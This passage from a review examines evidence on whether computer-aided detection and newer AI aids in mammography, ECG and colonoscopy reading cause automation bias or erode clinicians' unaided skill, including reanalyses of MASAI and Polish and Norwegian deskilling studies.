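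Physicians changed 42% of reports in 2011–12 and 18% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the software improved, but data in their table cast doubt on this as the whole explanation. Version 22 of the program produced most of the reports in both 2015–16 and 2019–20, yet the overall share that physicians changed fell from 48% to 22%. Even if the other versions account for as much of that fall as possible, physicians must have changed at least 41% of version 22's reports in the first period and at most 33% in the second. Something other than the software had changed, such as which physicians reviewed the reports or how closely they checked them.

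Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 25% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and the most senior group, with over 36 years, changed 28%. Junior physicians may trust the computer more or see fewer of its mistakes, but that would not explain the low rate in the most senior group. Eight physicians read more than half of the ECGs in the sample, so individual habits may explain much of the pattern.

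Lindow and colleagues suggest having expert readers recheck ECGs where this would prevent the most harm from false alarms, at the specialist anticoagulation services that see every Swedish patient who starts an anticoagulant. This would catch errors like those that led to treatment for the 12 patients. It would not help patients whose atrial fibrillation the computer had missed, because nobody would have referred them to the services.

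## Unaided skill after long use of CAD or computer ECG interpretation

A physician who has spent 20 years reading ECGs with a diagnosis already printed on them may have become worse at reading them without one. Hospital and clinic records can't show whether this happens, because the printout was there for every reading.

A brief literature search found no study that tested the same clinicians unaided before and after they began using CAD or an ECG program, though one may exist. The search found only indirect evidence, which consists of unaided readings by radiologists who normally used CAD, a few studies of teaching, and a large literature on how badly physicians read ECGs.

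### Radiologists who still read some mammograms without CAD

The closest thing to a measurement of unaided skill comes from Lehman and colleagues' study of 107 American radiologists who read digital mammograms both with and without CAD. The median radiologist used CAD for 93% of mammograms, but the group's sensitivity was higher without it, at 89.6%. If prompts had weakened these radiologists' ability to search a mammogram, they should have done badly on the few they read without CAD.

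The study also included 82 radiologists who never used CAD. The paper doesn't report their accuracy separately, but subtraction gives a rough estimate. The two groups' unaided readings included 639 cancers, of which the radiologists found 558. If the 107 radiologists in the other group saw cancers at the average rate, their readings included about 226 of the 639, and they found about 203 of those. The radiologists who never used CAD therefore found about 355 of the remaining 413. Their specificity can be estimated the same way.

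| Unaided readings | 107 radiologists who sometimes used CAD | 82 radiologists who never did |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 45,990 | 83,817 |
| Sensitivity | 89.6% | about 86% |
| Specificity | 89.6% | about 92% |
| d′ | about 2.5 | about 2.5 |

Reading without the software, the CAD users found more cancers than the other group but also recalled more healthy women. By a simple signal detection calculation, the two groups were equally good at telling cancer from normal tissue and differed only in how readily they recalled women. This is mild evidence against erosion of unaided skill. The difference in sensitivity has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the CAD users' true sensitivity could have been a point or two lower than the other group's. The groups also worked in different clinics, and nobody knows how they would have compared before CAD arrived.

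The bigger problem is that Lehman and colleagues give no dates for the unaided readings. They describe radiologists who practised "at some sites with CAD and at other sites without CAD", which suggests that many read both ways in the same years. But in the registries, digital mammography with CAD grew from 5% of screening in 2003 to 83% in 2012. Suppose a clinic bought a digital machine in 2005 and added CAD in 2006. All of its radiologists' unaided digital readings would date from before they had the software, so their sensitivity would be a baseline, and we couldn't use it to judge how much skill they retained after using CAD.

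The 107 radiologists' lower sensitivity with CAD (83.3%) could partly reflect a gradual loss of skill if their unaided readings came first, because the comparison did not adjust for the year of the examination. If they read both ways in the same years, a loss of skill would have lowered their sensitivity both with and without CAD and left the difference unchanged.

Even then, these radiologists are the wrong group for detecting a loss of skill. Someone who works at a clinic without CAD every few weeks keeps practising the unaided search, which may be enough to preserve the skill. The 82 radiologists who always used CAD had the most opportunity to lose it, but there are no unaided readings from them to check.

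Researchers with access to the registry records could compare the 107 radiologists' unaided readings from before and after each one first used CAD. But those readings include only about 226 cancers. With half on each side, the margin of error on the change in sensitivity would be about eight percentage points, so the comparison would detect only a severe loss.

### Leaving out the first year

Lehman and colleagues reported that their results did not change when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, but they did not publish the figures. Leaving out that year should have made CAD look better if radiologists had needed it to learn to use the prompts, and worse if they had grown careless with time.

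The check could easily miss a slow change. Suppose a radiologist's sensitivity with CAD was 87% in the first year, 85% in the second and 83% in the third. Dropping the first year would lower the average from 85% to 84%. That shift would not stand out, because the confidence interval for sensitivity with CAD ran from 83.6% to 86.9%.

The check also covers only aided reading. If a radiologist's own search weakened but the CAD prompts made up for what she no longer noticed, her sensitivity with CAD could stay the same for years, and the loss would appear only when she read without it.

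A small study from Wisconsin had clearer timing but measured less. Ridley, in *How will AI impact image interpretation process?*, describes four radiologists whose hospital did not use CAD. In 2013 their group began covering a community practice that did, and they read at both sites over the same three years. They recalled 11% of women at the hospital. The article reports 11.8% for the community practice, though its counts (545 of 4,874) give 11.2%. Either way, the difference was not statistically significant.

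The researchers counted recalls but not missed cancers, and a radiologist can recall as many women as before while missing more of those who have cancer. One of the researchers, Melissa Wein, suggested later study of whether radiologists might become overdependent on CAD. By then the hospital had also adopted CAD, and the group no longer had a site where its radiologists read without it.

### Learning to read with an aid

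Some radiologists hoped that CAD would help beginners. AuntMinnie's *Residents benefit from CAD for mammogram reading* reports a study by Corinne Balleyguier and colleagues at Necker Hospital in Paris, who argued that residents find mammography hard because they have little experience with subtle abnormalities. They tested the software on 110 mammograms, only 13 of which showed cancer, so finding one more cancer raises a reader's sensitivity by almost eight percentage points. Luo, Qian and Romilly (2005) also discussed using CAD in teaching, in *CAD-Aided Mammogram Training*.

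A resident who reads mammograms better with CAD prompts may have learned what a subtle cancer looks like, or may only be following the prompts. To find out which, a teacher would have to test the resident on new films without prompts, preferably months later, and compare her with residents who learned without the software.

Research on ECG teaching does include tests of this kind, but for other teaching tools. Berndt, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *The influence of prompts on final year medical students' learning process*, studied 100 students in Munich. Their prompts were written questions, unrelated to CAD marks or the text an ECG machine prints. One kind asked students to justify their answers. The other asked them to identify a mistake they had made, say what type it was and suggest how to avoid it.

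The researchers randomly assigned the students to get one kind of question, both kinds or neither. Each student worked through four online cases and then took a test of 40 questions on nine ECGs. Neither kind of question improved the scores. Students who had justified their answers felt more confident in the test, but they had already been more confident before the teaching began.

This study provides no evidence about learning from a computer's diagnosis, because no student saw one. Its design is still a useful model, with a test beforehand, random assignment, a group taught without the tool, and a final test that everyone takes under the same conditions. A researcher could repeat the study with a printed computer interpretation in place of the written questions, though a test on the same afternoon would measure learning but not retention.

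In *Physician Training for Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, a meta-analysis of 59 studies, "computer-assisted" refers to teaching that students receive on a computer, which readers can mistake for computer interpretation of ECGs.

### Low scores on ECG tests

People who suspect that computer printouts have damaged physicians' skill can cite how poorly physicians read ECGs. *Accuracy of Physicians' Electrocardiogram Interpretations* (Cook, Oh and Pusic, 2020) pooled 78 studies, with more than 10,000 participants according to NEJM Journal Watch. Before any training in the studies, accuracy was 42.0% for medical students, 55.8% for residents, 68.5% for practising physicians and 74.9% for cardiologists. Across all levels, median accuracy was 54% before training and 67% after it.

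These scores are low, but we cannot attribute them to computer interpretation without knowing how similar physicians who had not used it would score. Few such physicians are left, at least in the United States, where *The Computerized ECG* (Smulyan, 2018) puts the number of computer interpretations at more than 100 million a year.

The differences among the four groups don't show whether long use of printouts affects unaided skill either. Students scored lowest, though they have had the least time to lose a skill. Cardiologists scored highest and have probably seen the most printouts, but they have also had the most training and practice. Each of the four averages could hide a harmful or a beneficial effect of printouts.

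Today's scores can't be compared with those of physicians who worked before printouts were common, because the tests were too different. Old studies are available, as the 2003 review *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* searched the literature back to 1966. But JournalFeed's *How Accurate Is Your ECG Interpretation?* notes that researchers wrote most of the tests in Cook's meta-analysis for their own studies, that many had only about ten questions, and that no standard set of tracings exists. On a ten-question test, a physician whose true accuracy is 55% will often score from 40% to 70% by chance.

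Averaging over many physicians removes most of that noise but not the effect of the tracings. The five cardiologists in *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information*, which used 50 complicated ECGs from hospital inpatients in Tianjin, got only 46.8% right without the aid being tested. That is 28 points below the cardiologists in Cook's meta-analysis. Five people are a small sample, but the researchers attributed their participants' low scores partly to harder tracings. If one of these tests had come from 1980 and the other from 2020, readers could easily have mistaken the difference for a change in skill.

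The average skill of the people reading ECGs can also fall without anyone getting worse. *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs* states that less experienced physicians increasingly read ECGs and rely more heavily on the computer. Suppose cardiologists once read 80% of a hospital's ECGs and residents 20%, with the accuracy that Cook and colleagues report for each group. If each group now reads half, average accuracy has fallen from 71% to 65%. Computer interpretation may have caused this fall by making hospitals comfortable with residents reading more ECGs, but retraining cardiologists would not reverse it, because no reader has lost any skill.

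According to the 2003 review, most standards for ECG competency rested on expert consensus rather than on trials that followed patients. Without an established number of readings needed to maintain the skill, nobody can work out how much of a physician's practice computer interpretation can safely replace.

### Skill lost and skill never gained

Ten years of reading ECGs with the computer's interpretation printed on them could leave both an experienced cardiologist and a first-year resident poor at reading tracings without it. The cardiologist may have lost the skill, while the resident may never have learned it because she always saw the computer's answer before working out her own.

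Boltri, Hash and Vogel (2003), in *Are Family Practice Residents able to Interpret Electrocardiograms?*, offer some evidence that residents did not get better at reading ECGs over a year of training. They tested 52 residents in five American family medicine programmes on 15 ECGs at the start of the academic year. They retested the residents in their own programme at the end of the year and found that average scores had not changed. The residents were more likely to misread heart attacks, ischaemia and atrial fibrillation, which are among the most important findings.

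If the five programmes were of similar size, the retest covered only about ten people and could have missed a modest improvement. The study compared residents at the start and end of one year, but did not compare those who trained with printouts to those who trained without them. Poor teaching, too few ECGs or reliance on the machine could each explain the result.

Testing the same people before and after would detect the cardiologist's loss but could miss the resident's. In an invented example, a student who scores 42% would reach 65% by the end of residency if she learned on bare tracings, but 56% if she learned with printouts. The before-and-after tests would show that the resident who used printouts had improved by 14 points. Only a comparison with a resident who learned on bare tracings would show that she was nine points worse off.

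A cardiologist who has lost the skill of reading ECGs unaided might recover it with some practice on tracings without computer interpretations, but a resident who never learned it needs to be taught. Until then, she is poorly placed to check the computer's interpretation.

### A study that could have settled the question

The basic measurement is the change in unaided accuracy among clinicians who adopt the aid, minus the change among similar clinicians who don't:

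effect on retained skill = (U_later − U_before, with the aid) − (U_later − U_before, without it)

Here U is accuracy in unaided reading. Suppose the unaided sensitivity of radiologists who adopt CAD falls from 80% to 78% over five years, while that of radiologists without it rises from 80% to 83% through experience. CAD has then left the adopters five points below where they would have been without it, although their sensitivity fell by only two. If the comparison group had instead fallen to 75%, perhaps because screening had become busier, CAD would have preserved three points that the adopters would otherwise have lost.

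Clinics that bought CAD early may have differed from the rest, so ideally the researchers would have assigned installation dates at random. Clinics that all planned to buy the software could have drawn lots for who got it first, and the later ones would have served as the comparison until they got it.

Each clinician would take an unaided test before the system was installed and again every year or two. The researchers could prepare several sets of films and have different readers take them in different orders, so that each set appeared equally often at each stage. Readers then could not rely on remembering the films, and differences in difficulty between sets would not be mistaken for changes in skill. The researchers would give no feedback on the tests, because feedback would train the readers. They would also show no computer prompts, even after the reader had answered, because a reader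 who expects prompts may search less.

Tests of unaided skill should include the tasks that the aid mostly performs, since clinicians have the most opportunity to stop practising those. These are finding small clusters of calcifications on mammograms, and measuring intervals and identifying rhythms on ECGs.

Researchers had already shown that parts of this were practical. According to the medical news site Patient Care, the study by Taplin, Rutter and Lehman had 19 radiologists read the same 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. Urban, Longton and colleagues enrolled 35 radiologists in a film-reading programme with five sessions. De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues (2012), in *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, came closer to measuring unaided skill repeatedly. Six readers went through four rounds of 35 chest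 X-rays, scoring each film without CAD and then with it, and received feedback after each round. This gives unaided scores at four points, but over a short period and without a comparison group that never used CAD. CAD prompts also always followed the unaided reading.

With about 50 radiologists in each group, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point loss in unaided sensitivity. This estimate assumes that each radiologist's test contained 60 cancers, as the first British test set did, and that unaided sensitivity was about 80%. Chance alone would then make one person's score vary by about five points from test to test, and the estimate assumes that real changes in skill differed between people by a similar amount. Fifty film readers had already read 180 cases twice for the British study. Keeping 100 radiologists in a study for five years would have been harder than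 recruiting them.

In the United States, researchers had only a short time to recruit a comparison group of radiologists who did not use CAD. A survey reported by Radiology Business found that 91.4% of digital mammography facilities used the software in 2008 and 92.3% in 2016. The few radiologists still working without it by then may well have been unusual in other ways.

An ECG version would be easier to arrange even now, because a hospital can hide the computer's printed interpretation. It could randomly assign new residents to see the interpretation immediately or only after writing down their own, then test both groups each year on tracings without it. The second group would still see the computer's interpretation, so the trial could not measure the full effect of never having had it. But those residents would practise reading every tracing themselves first, and every patient's ECG would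 still be checked by computer.

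## What the older findings predict for deep-learning aids

The neural networks that companies now sell for reading mammograms and ECGs learn from many labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. Studies of the older aids suggest four predictions about the newer ones. Readers will lose accuracy on cases that the aid gets wrong. The average effect will depend on the aid's accuracy and on the mix of cases. Weaker and stronger readers will respond differently. A benefit measured while readers use the aid will not show how much skill they keep without it. Much of the newer evidence, especially on the last prediction, comes from colonoscopy, where similar software marks growths on live video of the bowel.

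### How the newer aids differ

Deep-learning aids improve on older ones mainly by raising fewer false alarms. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes a commercial program, tested on Norwegian screening mammograms, that scores each examination from 1 to 10. One version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. The ImageChecker, an older aid, did about as well on the first British test set (90% and 45%).

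In the sample that Gilbert and colleagues studied, the ImageChecker put at least one prompt on 64% of normal mammograms. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial in which a deep-learning program scored examinations from 1 to 10, only about one examination in ten got the top score. If each program flagged 40 of the 50 cancers among 10,000 women, about 1 in 160 of the women flagged by the ImageChecker would have cancer, compared with about 1 in 25 of those given the top score.

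| | Older program | Newer program |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | about 6,400 | 1,000 |
| Flagged women who have cancer | 1 in 160 | 1 in 25 |
| Unflagged women who have cancer | 1 in 360 | 1 in 900 |

A radiologist has much better reason to take the newer program's flag seriously, and also to relax when there isn't one. (The comparison counts flagged women. A flagged mammogram may carry more than one mark.)

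*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that one commercial program, working alone, outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. In laboratory reading studies, such programs had an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for human readers. The advantage disappeared when researchers compared the programs with radiologists' original decisions on consecutive screening examinations. Laboratory tests may therefore overstate how well the software would perform in a clinic.

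The output of mammography aids has changed too. ImageChecker prompts showed readers where to look. A newer program may outline the area and add a suspicion score, or suggest a category on radiologists' reporting scale. These assessments resemble the diagnosis on an ECG printout, so the experiments with false ECG diagnoses are now relevant to mammography as well.

Screening programmes also use the software at different points. In MASAI, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the software also supported their reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an arrangement from the ScreenTrustCAD study in which two radiologists read without seeing the software's result. A high enough score sent the examination to their consensus meeting even if neither had flagged it. The software could not influence the first readings,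 though it might still influence the meeting.

### When the newer aid is wrong

In the older experiments, British film readers recalled fewer cancers that CAD had left unmarked, and American residents accepted two-thirds of an ECG program's wrong statements. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, ran an early test of whether radiologists would also follow wrong advice that they believed came from AI. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale while seeing a suggested category for each. The suggestions were right on the first 10 mammograms, which were used for training, and wrong on 12 of the other 40.

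| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps of 37 to 60 points combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, and there was no unaided reading to separate the two. In the Brno ECG experiment, harm accounted for only about 8 of the 47 points. If the inexperienced radiologists' gap divided in the same way, they would have lost about 10 points to wrong suggestions, and their unaided accuracy would have been about 30%. That seems low for trained radiologists, so their true loss was probably larger.

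A wrong category also does not always lead to a wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents, groups the categories by what a doctor would do next, with 1 and 2 as benign, 3 as intermediate, and 4 and 5 as malignant. A radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion to change a 4 to a 5 makes an error that may not affect the patient.

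The same simulation counted a resident as showing automation bias whenever their answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. That rule overstates the bias, because residents make some of the same mistakes when reading unaided, as Tsai's residents did.

The later paper *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers assess 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), once with AI marks and once without. Some marks falsely flagged harmless variations in the arteries. For scans that the AI falsely marked, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

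This is a cleaner measure of harm, but the 30 readings in each group seem to come from three people. The experiment also measured the response to false marks but not to missing ones.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. In another trial he reviews, wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in how AI works. He classes the evidence of harm as a "signal", his term for a finding from a single study or from a design open to other explanations.

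As the older findings predicted, mammography readers lose accuracy when the aid is wrong, though the size of the loss remains uncertain. The studies of neural networks for ECGs described earlier do not test this prediction, because no physician in them saw the network's answer while reading.

An ECG experiment that tests the prediction should include the certainty figures a network can print, because readers in the SPICED-ACS survey did worst when the stated certainty was high. It should also include tracings of heart attacks that the network misses, with and without a printed "normal", because most of the older ECG experiments tested false diagnoses.

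### MASAI and the average effect

Registry data suggested that older CAD had a net effect close to zero. According to the formula for the net change in sensitivity, a program that marks more of the cancers readers miss should do better. MASAI is the best test of this prediction because researchers randomly assigned women to the two ways of reading.

According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, a trial covered 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read each mammogram that the AI scored 1 to 9, and two read each one it scored 10.

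The trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), counted cancers that surfaced between screening rounds or within two years of the last scheduled screen. Sánchez summarises the results:

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
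| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or higher | 38 | 48 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. The trial was designed to show that interval cancers would not become appreciably more common, and it did. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but chance could explain it, since the confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

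Judging by the rates, the AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, so about 65 of the extra detections need another explanation. Some were probably cancers that standard reading would have found at a later screen. Others may have been slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis), and chance may account for some. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

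The 29% may also overstate the lasting gain, because it may include a backlog of cancers found in the first round, as in the illustration of Nishikawa's point about CAD. A second round of screening with AI would probably show a smaller gain.

Even so, deep-learning software has done better against double reading than the older software did. In the British trial CADET II, one reader with CAD only matched two readers. In MASAI, deep-learning software replaced the second reader for about 90% of mammograms, and screening found far more cancers than standard double reading.

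Other studies used the software in different roles and mostly found smaller gains. The meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, a Korean study of radiologists reading alone. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports results from the Danish programme and from PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women.

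| Study | How radiologists used the AI | Cancers found, relative to reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | To choose one or two readers, and as support | 1.29 |
| PRAIM | In routine German screening | 1.18 |
| Denmark | With double reading | 1.17 |
| AI-STREAM | As support for one reader | 1.14 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | In place of one of two readers | 1.04 |

The Danish and German comparisons were not randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gains. AI-STREAM appears to have compared two readings of the same mammograms. If the unaided reading came first, AI-STREAM may share the weakness of the sequential CAD studies. The meta-analysis pools MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM into a ratio of 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55), but advises against using the figure because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

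As the older work predicted, the mix of cases matters. In the Norwegian tests, a newer version of the program gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers hardly changed (44.5% against 45.0%). The upgrade therefore helped mainly with cancers that radiologists already find. Under the City University London model, which treats reader and software as one system, such an improvement adds little.

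Colonoscopy shows a similar pattern. Doctors judge its quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancer. In two randomised trials described by Sánchez, AI raised the rate from 20.3% to 29.1% and from 40.4% to 54.8%. But a trial abstract in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* reports 54.7% with AI and 53.9% without it. The endoscopists in that trial already found adenomas so often that AI had little room to raise the rate.

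The prediction about the average effect has therefore held. But a better average does not show that readers kept their own skill, or even that they read every kind of case as well as before. Suppose the software flagged 80% of the cancers in MASAI. Detection could have risen by 8.4 points on flagged cancers and stayed the same on the rest. It could also have risen by 12 points on flagged cancers and fallen by 14.5 points on the rest. Either would produce the 6.7-point rise in sensitivity that the trial measured.

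The trial's main analyses also did not test radiologists without the software after a period of using it. If the same people read for both groups, some loss of skill might have affected the standard group's results. That group's sensitivity of 73.8% was slightly above the 69.9% to 71.7% that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives for German double reading in 2011–2016. There is therefore no sign of a large loss, but the two countries' programmes differ in too many ways for this comparison to rule out a small one.

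### Weaker and stronger readers

The re-analysis of the British film-reading study suggested that CAD helped weaker readers and harmed the six best. In Brno, trainees outside cardiology accepted more of the false ECG proposals. Newer studies support the idea that less experienced readers follow an aid more readily, whether or not it is right.

Dratsch's three groups scored almost the same when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did twice as well as the inexperienced ones. The inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow suggested ratings that were too high. In the aneurysm study, false marks influenced the inexperienced readers most. Neither study supports the idea that an aid's errors harm the most experienced readers most.

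*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Seven were inexperienced, having performed 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other six had done more. The researchers measured how often an examination found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres. With AI, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among the inexperienced endoscopists. Among the experienced ones, it was 28.3% before AI and 26.7% with it, a difference that chance could explain.

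The trial in *Late-breaking trials in IBD* found a similar divide for sessile serrated lesions, a type of polyp that looks quite different from an ordinary adenoma. Endoscopists who had done 5,000 to 9,999 colonoscopies found these lesions in 11.9% of examinations with AI and 3.6% without it. Those who had done at least 10,000 found them in 7.0% with AI and 7.5% without it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, nonetheless concludes that AI seems to help endoscopists at all levels of experience.

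Experience is a poor measure of ability. In Norway, the inexperienced endoscopists found polyps more often than the experienced ones in every phase, although the two groups examined different patients. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, came closer to measuring ability by grouping Japanese endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate before AI was introduced. Both the high detectors, who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations, and the low detectors improved with AI.

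The prediction has held for inexperienced readers, though some of the groups were tiny. The claim that the best readers become less accurate with an aid remains unconfirmed. A fair test would rank readers by their unaided accuracy in one session, then compare their aided and unaided reading in other sessions, especially on cancers that the software misses. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided session for ranking readers.

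### Unaided skill after AI: the Polish colonoscopy study

Several colonoscopy studies now come close to the before-and-after test of unaided skill that is missing for CAD and ECG programs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI late in 2021 and then turned it on or off according to the date of the examination. The study compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations on the AI-off days in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to allow for the time endoscopists needed to get used to it.

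The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

The patients seen after AI arrived were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged, and the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI arrived. But the study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, and several other things had changed.

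Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from the waiting list. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Endoscopists may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons missing from the records. The reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases. The researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

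The results by centre, worked out from the published counts, show that most of the fall came from two places:

| Centre | Detection rate before AI | Unaided rate after AI arrived | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 points |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 points |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 points |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 points |

Centres 1 and 3 had the highest rates at the start. Their endoscopists may have had more skill to lose, but Budzyń and colleagues suggest regression to the mean as a possible explanation.

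Examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but lower than the 28.4% before AI arrived. In a trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, so the AI-assisted rate should have been about 34% if nothing else had changed. Detection was therefore lower than expected both with and without AI. A change in patients or workload would produce this pattern, and so would a loss of vigilance that affected all of the endoscopists' work and that the software only partly offset.

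Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that if using AI makes endoscopists worse when they work without it, the group without AI in a randomised trial performs below its normal standard and the trial overstates the software's benefit. In Poland, a comparison within the same months would show a gain of about 3 points with AI, while a comparison with the earlier period would show a loss of about 3.

### Replies and later studies

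In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguished automation bias from what they called skill reallocation. When software reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They did not consider this harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the software fails. They proposed measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off.

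In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cited an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on. This fits the incomplete search seen in eye-tracking studies of simulated CAD, but the experiment measured search while the aid was in use, not skill afterwards. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials were needed to show whether the effect was real. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

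Pedersen and colleagues found no such fall in their 5,013 Norwegian colonoscopies. After they removed the AI, the experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 27.2% of examinations, compared with 28.3% at the start. The confidence interval allows for a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%, which just excludes a relative fall as large as the Polish one.

The inexperienced endoscopists' polyp detection rate was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Most of the gain that remained after removal reflects which endoscopists did the examinations. After adjustment for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The group performed better with the software but showed no measurable lasting gain or loss of skill.

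The Norwegian study is not a direct replication, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once endoscopists stop using AI. This is plausible, because people with an average of nearly 28 years' experience seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months, but they might well pay less attention on a day without the software after growing used to its help.

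The Norwegian result is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. AI did not improve the experienced endoscopists' detection, so they may have paid it little attention and had little chance to become dependent on it. Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill, particularly among the inexperienced endoscopists, who had been in the study an average of 17 months longer in the last phase than in the first.

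Okumura and colleagues studied a single Japanese centre for three years, where half of the examination rooms had AI. They tracked performance with CUSUM, a running total that rises or falls with each result. Without AI, clinicians with high detection rates continued to improve, while those with low rates did not change significantly. They suggest that skill gained with AI may have carried over to unaided work.

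But the doctors used both kinds of room throughout, and the study had no comparison group that never used AI. The matched patients also differed, with 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) gives unmeasured differences between the patients as the most likely reason. Such differences could also affect the adenoma detection rate.

There is less evidence on doctors who learn with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of endoscopists trained with and without AI, and reported better quality measures for those trained with it. This kind of comparison is suited to detecting skills that trainees never gain, but only six endoscopists took part, so the result may reflect differences in individual talent.

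As the older findings predicted, clinicians' results with an aid have not shown how much skill they retain without it. In Norway, beginners improved with AI but returned to about their earlier level without it. In Poland, AI-assisted examinations found more adenomas than unaided ones in the same months, but the unaided rate had fallen below its starting level. Studies disagree on the separate question of whether AI causes lasting deskilling, and neither MASAI nor the reader experiments tested this for mammography or ECGs.

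### Whether weak aids make poor precedents

One could argue that the older findings are a bad guide because the older aids were bad. Radiologists had to dismiss about 97% of CAD's marks, so they understandably ignored some correct ones and gained little. Readers trust a more accurate program more, and following it leads to fewer errors. On this view, MASAI shows what a good aid can do, and the disappointing results in the registry studies reflect the ImageChecker's limitations more than the readers'.

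The near-zero average effect of CAD gave no reason to expect the same from a network that flags only about a sixth as many healthy women. The older findings on readers' errors when the aid is wrong are harder to dismiss, because the weakness of the old programs may have limited the harm by discouraging reliance. Readers who see few false marks have more reason to trust the aid when it marks nothing.

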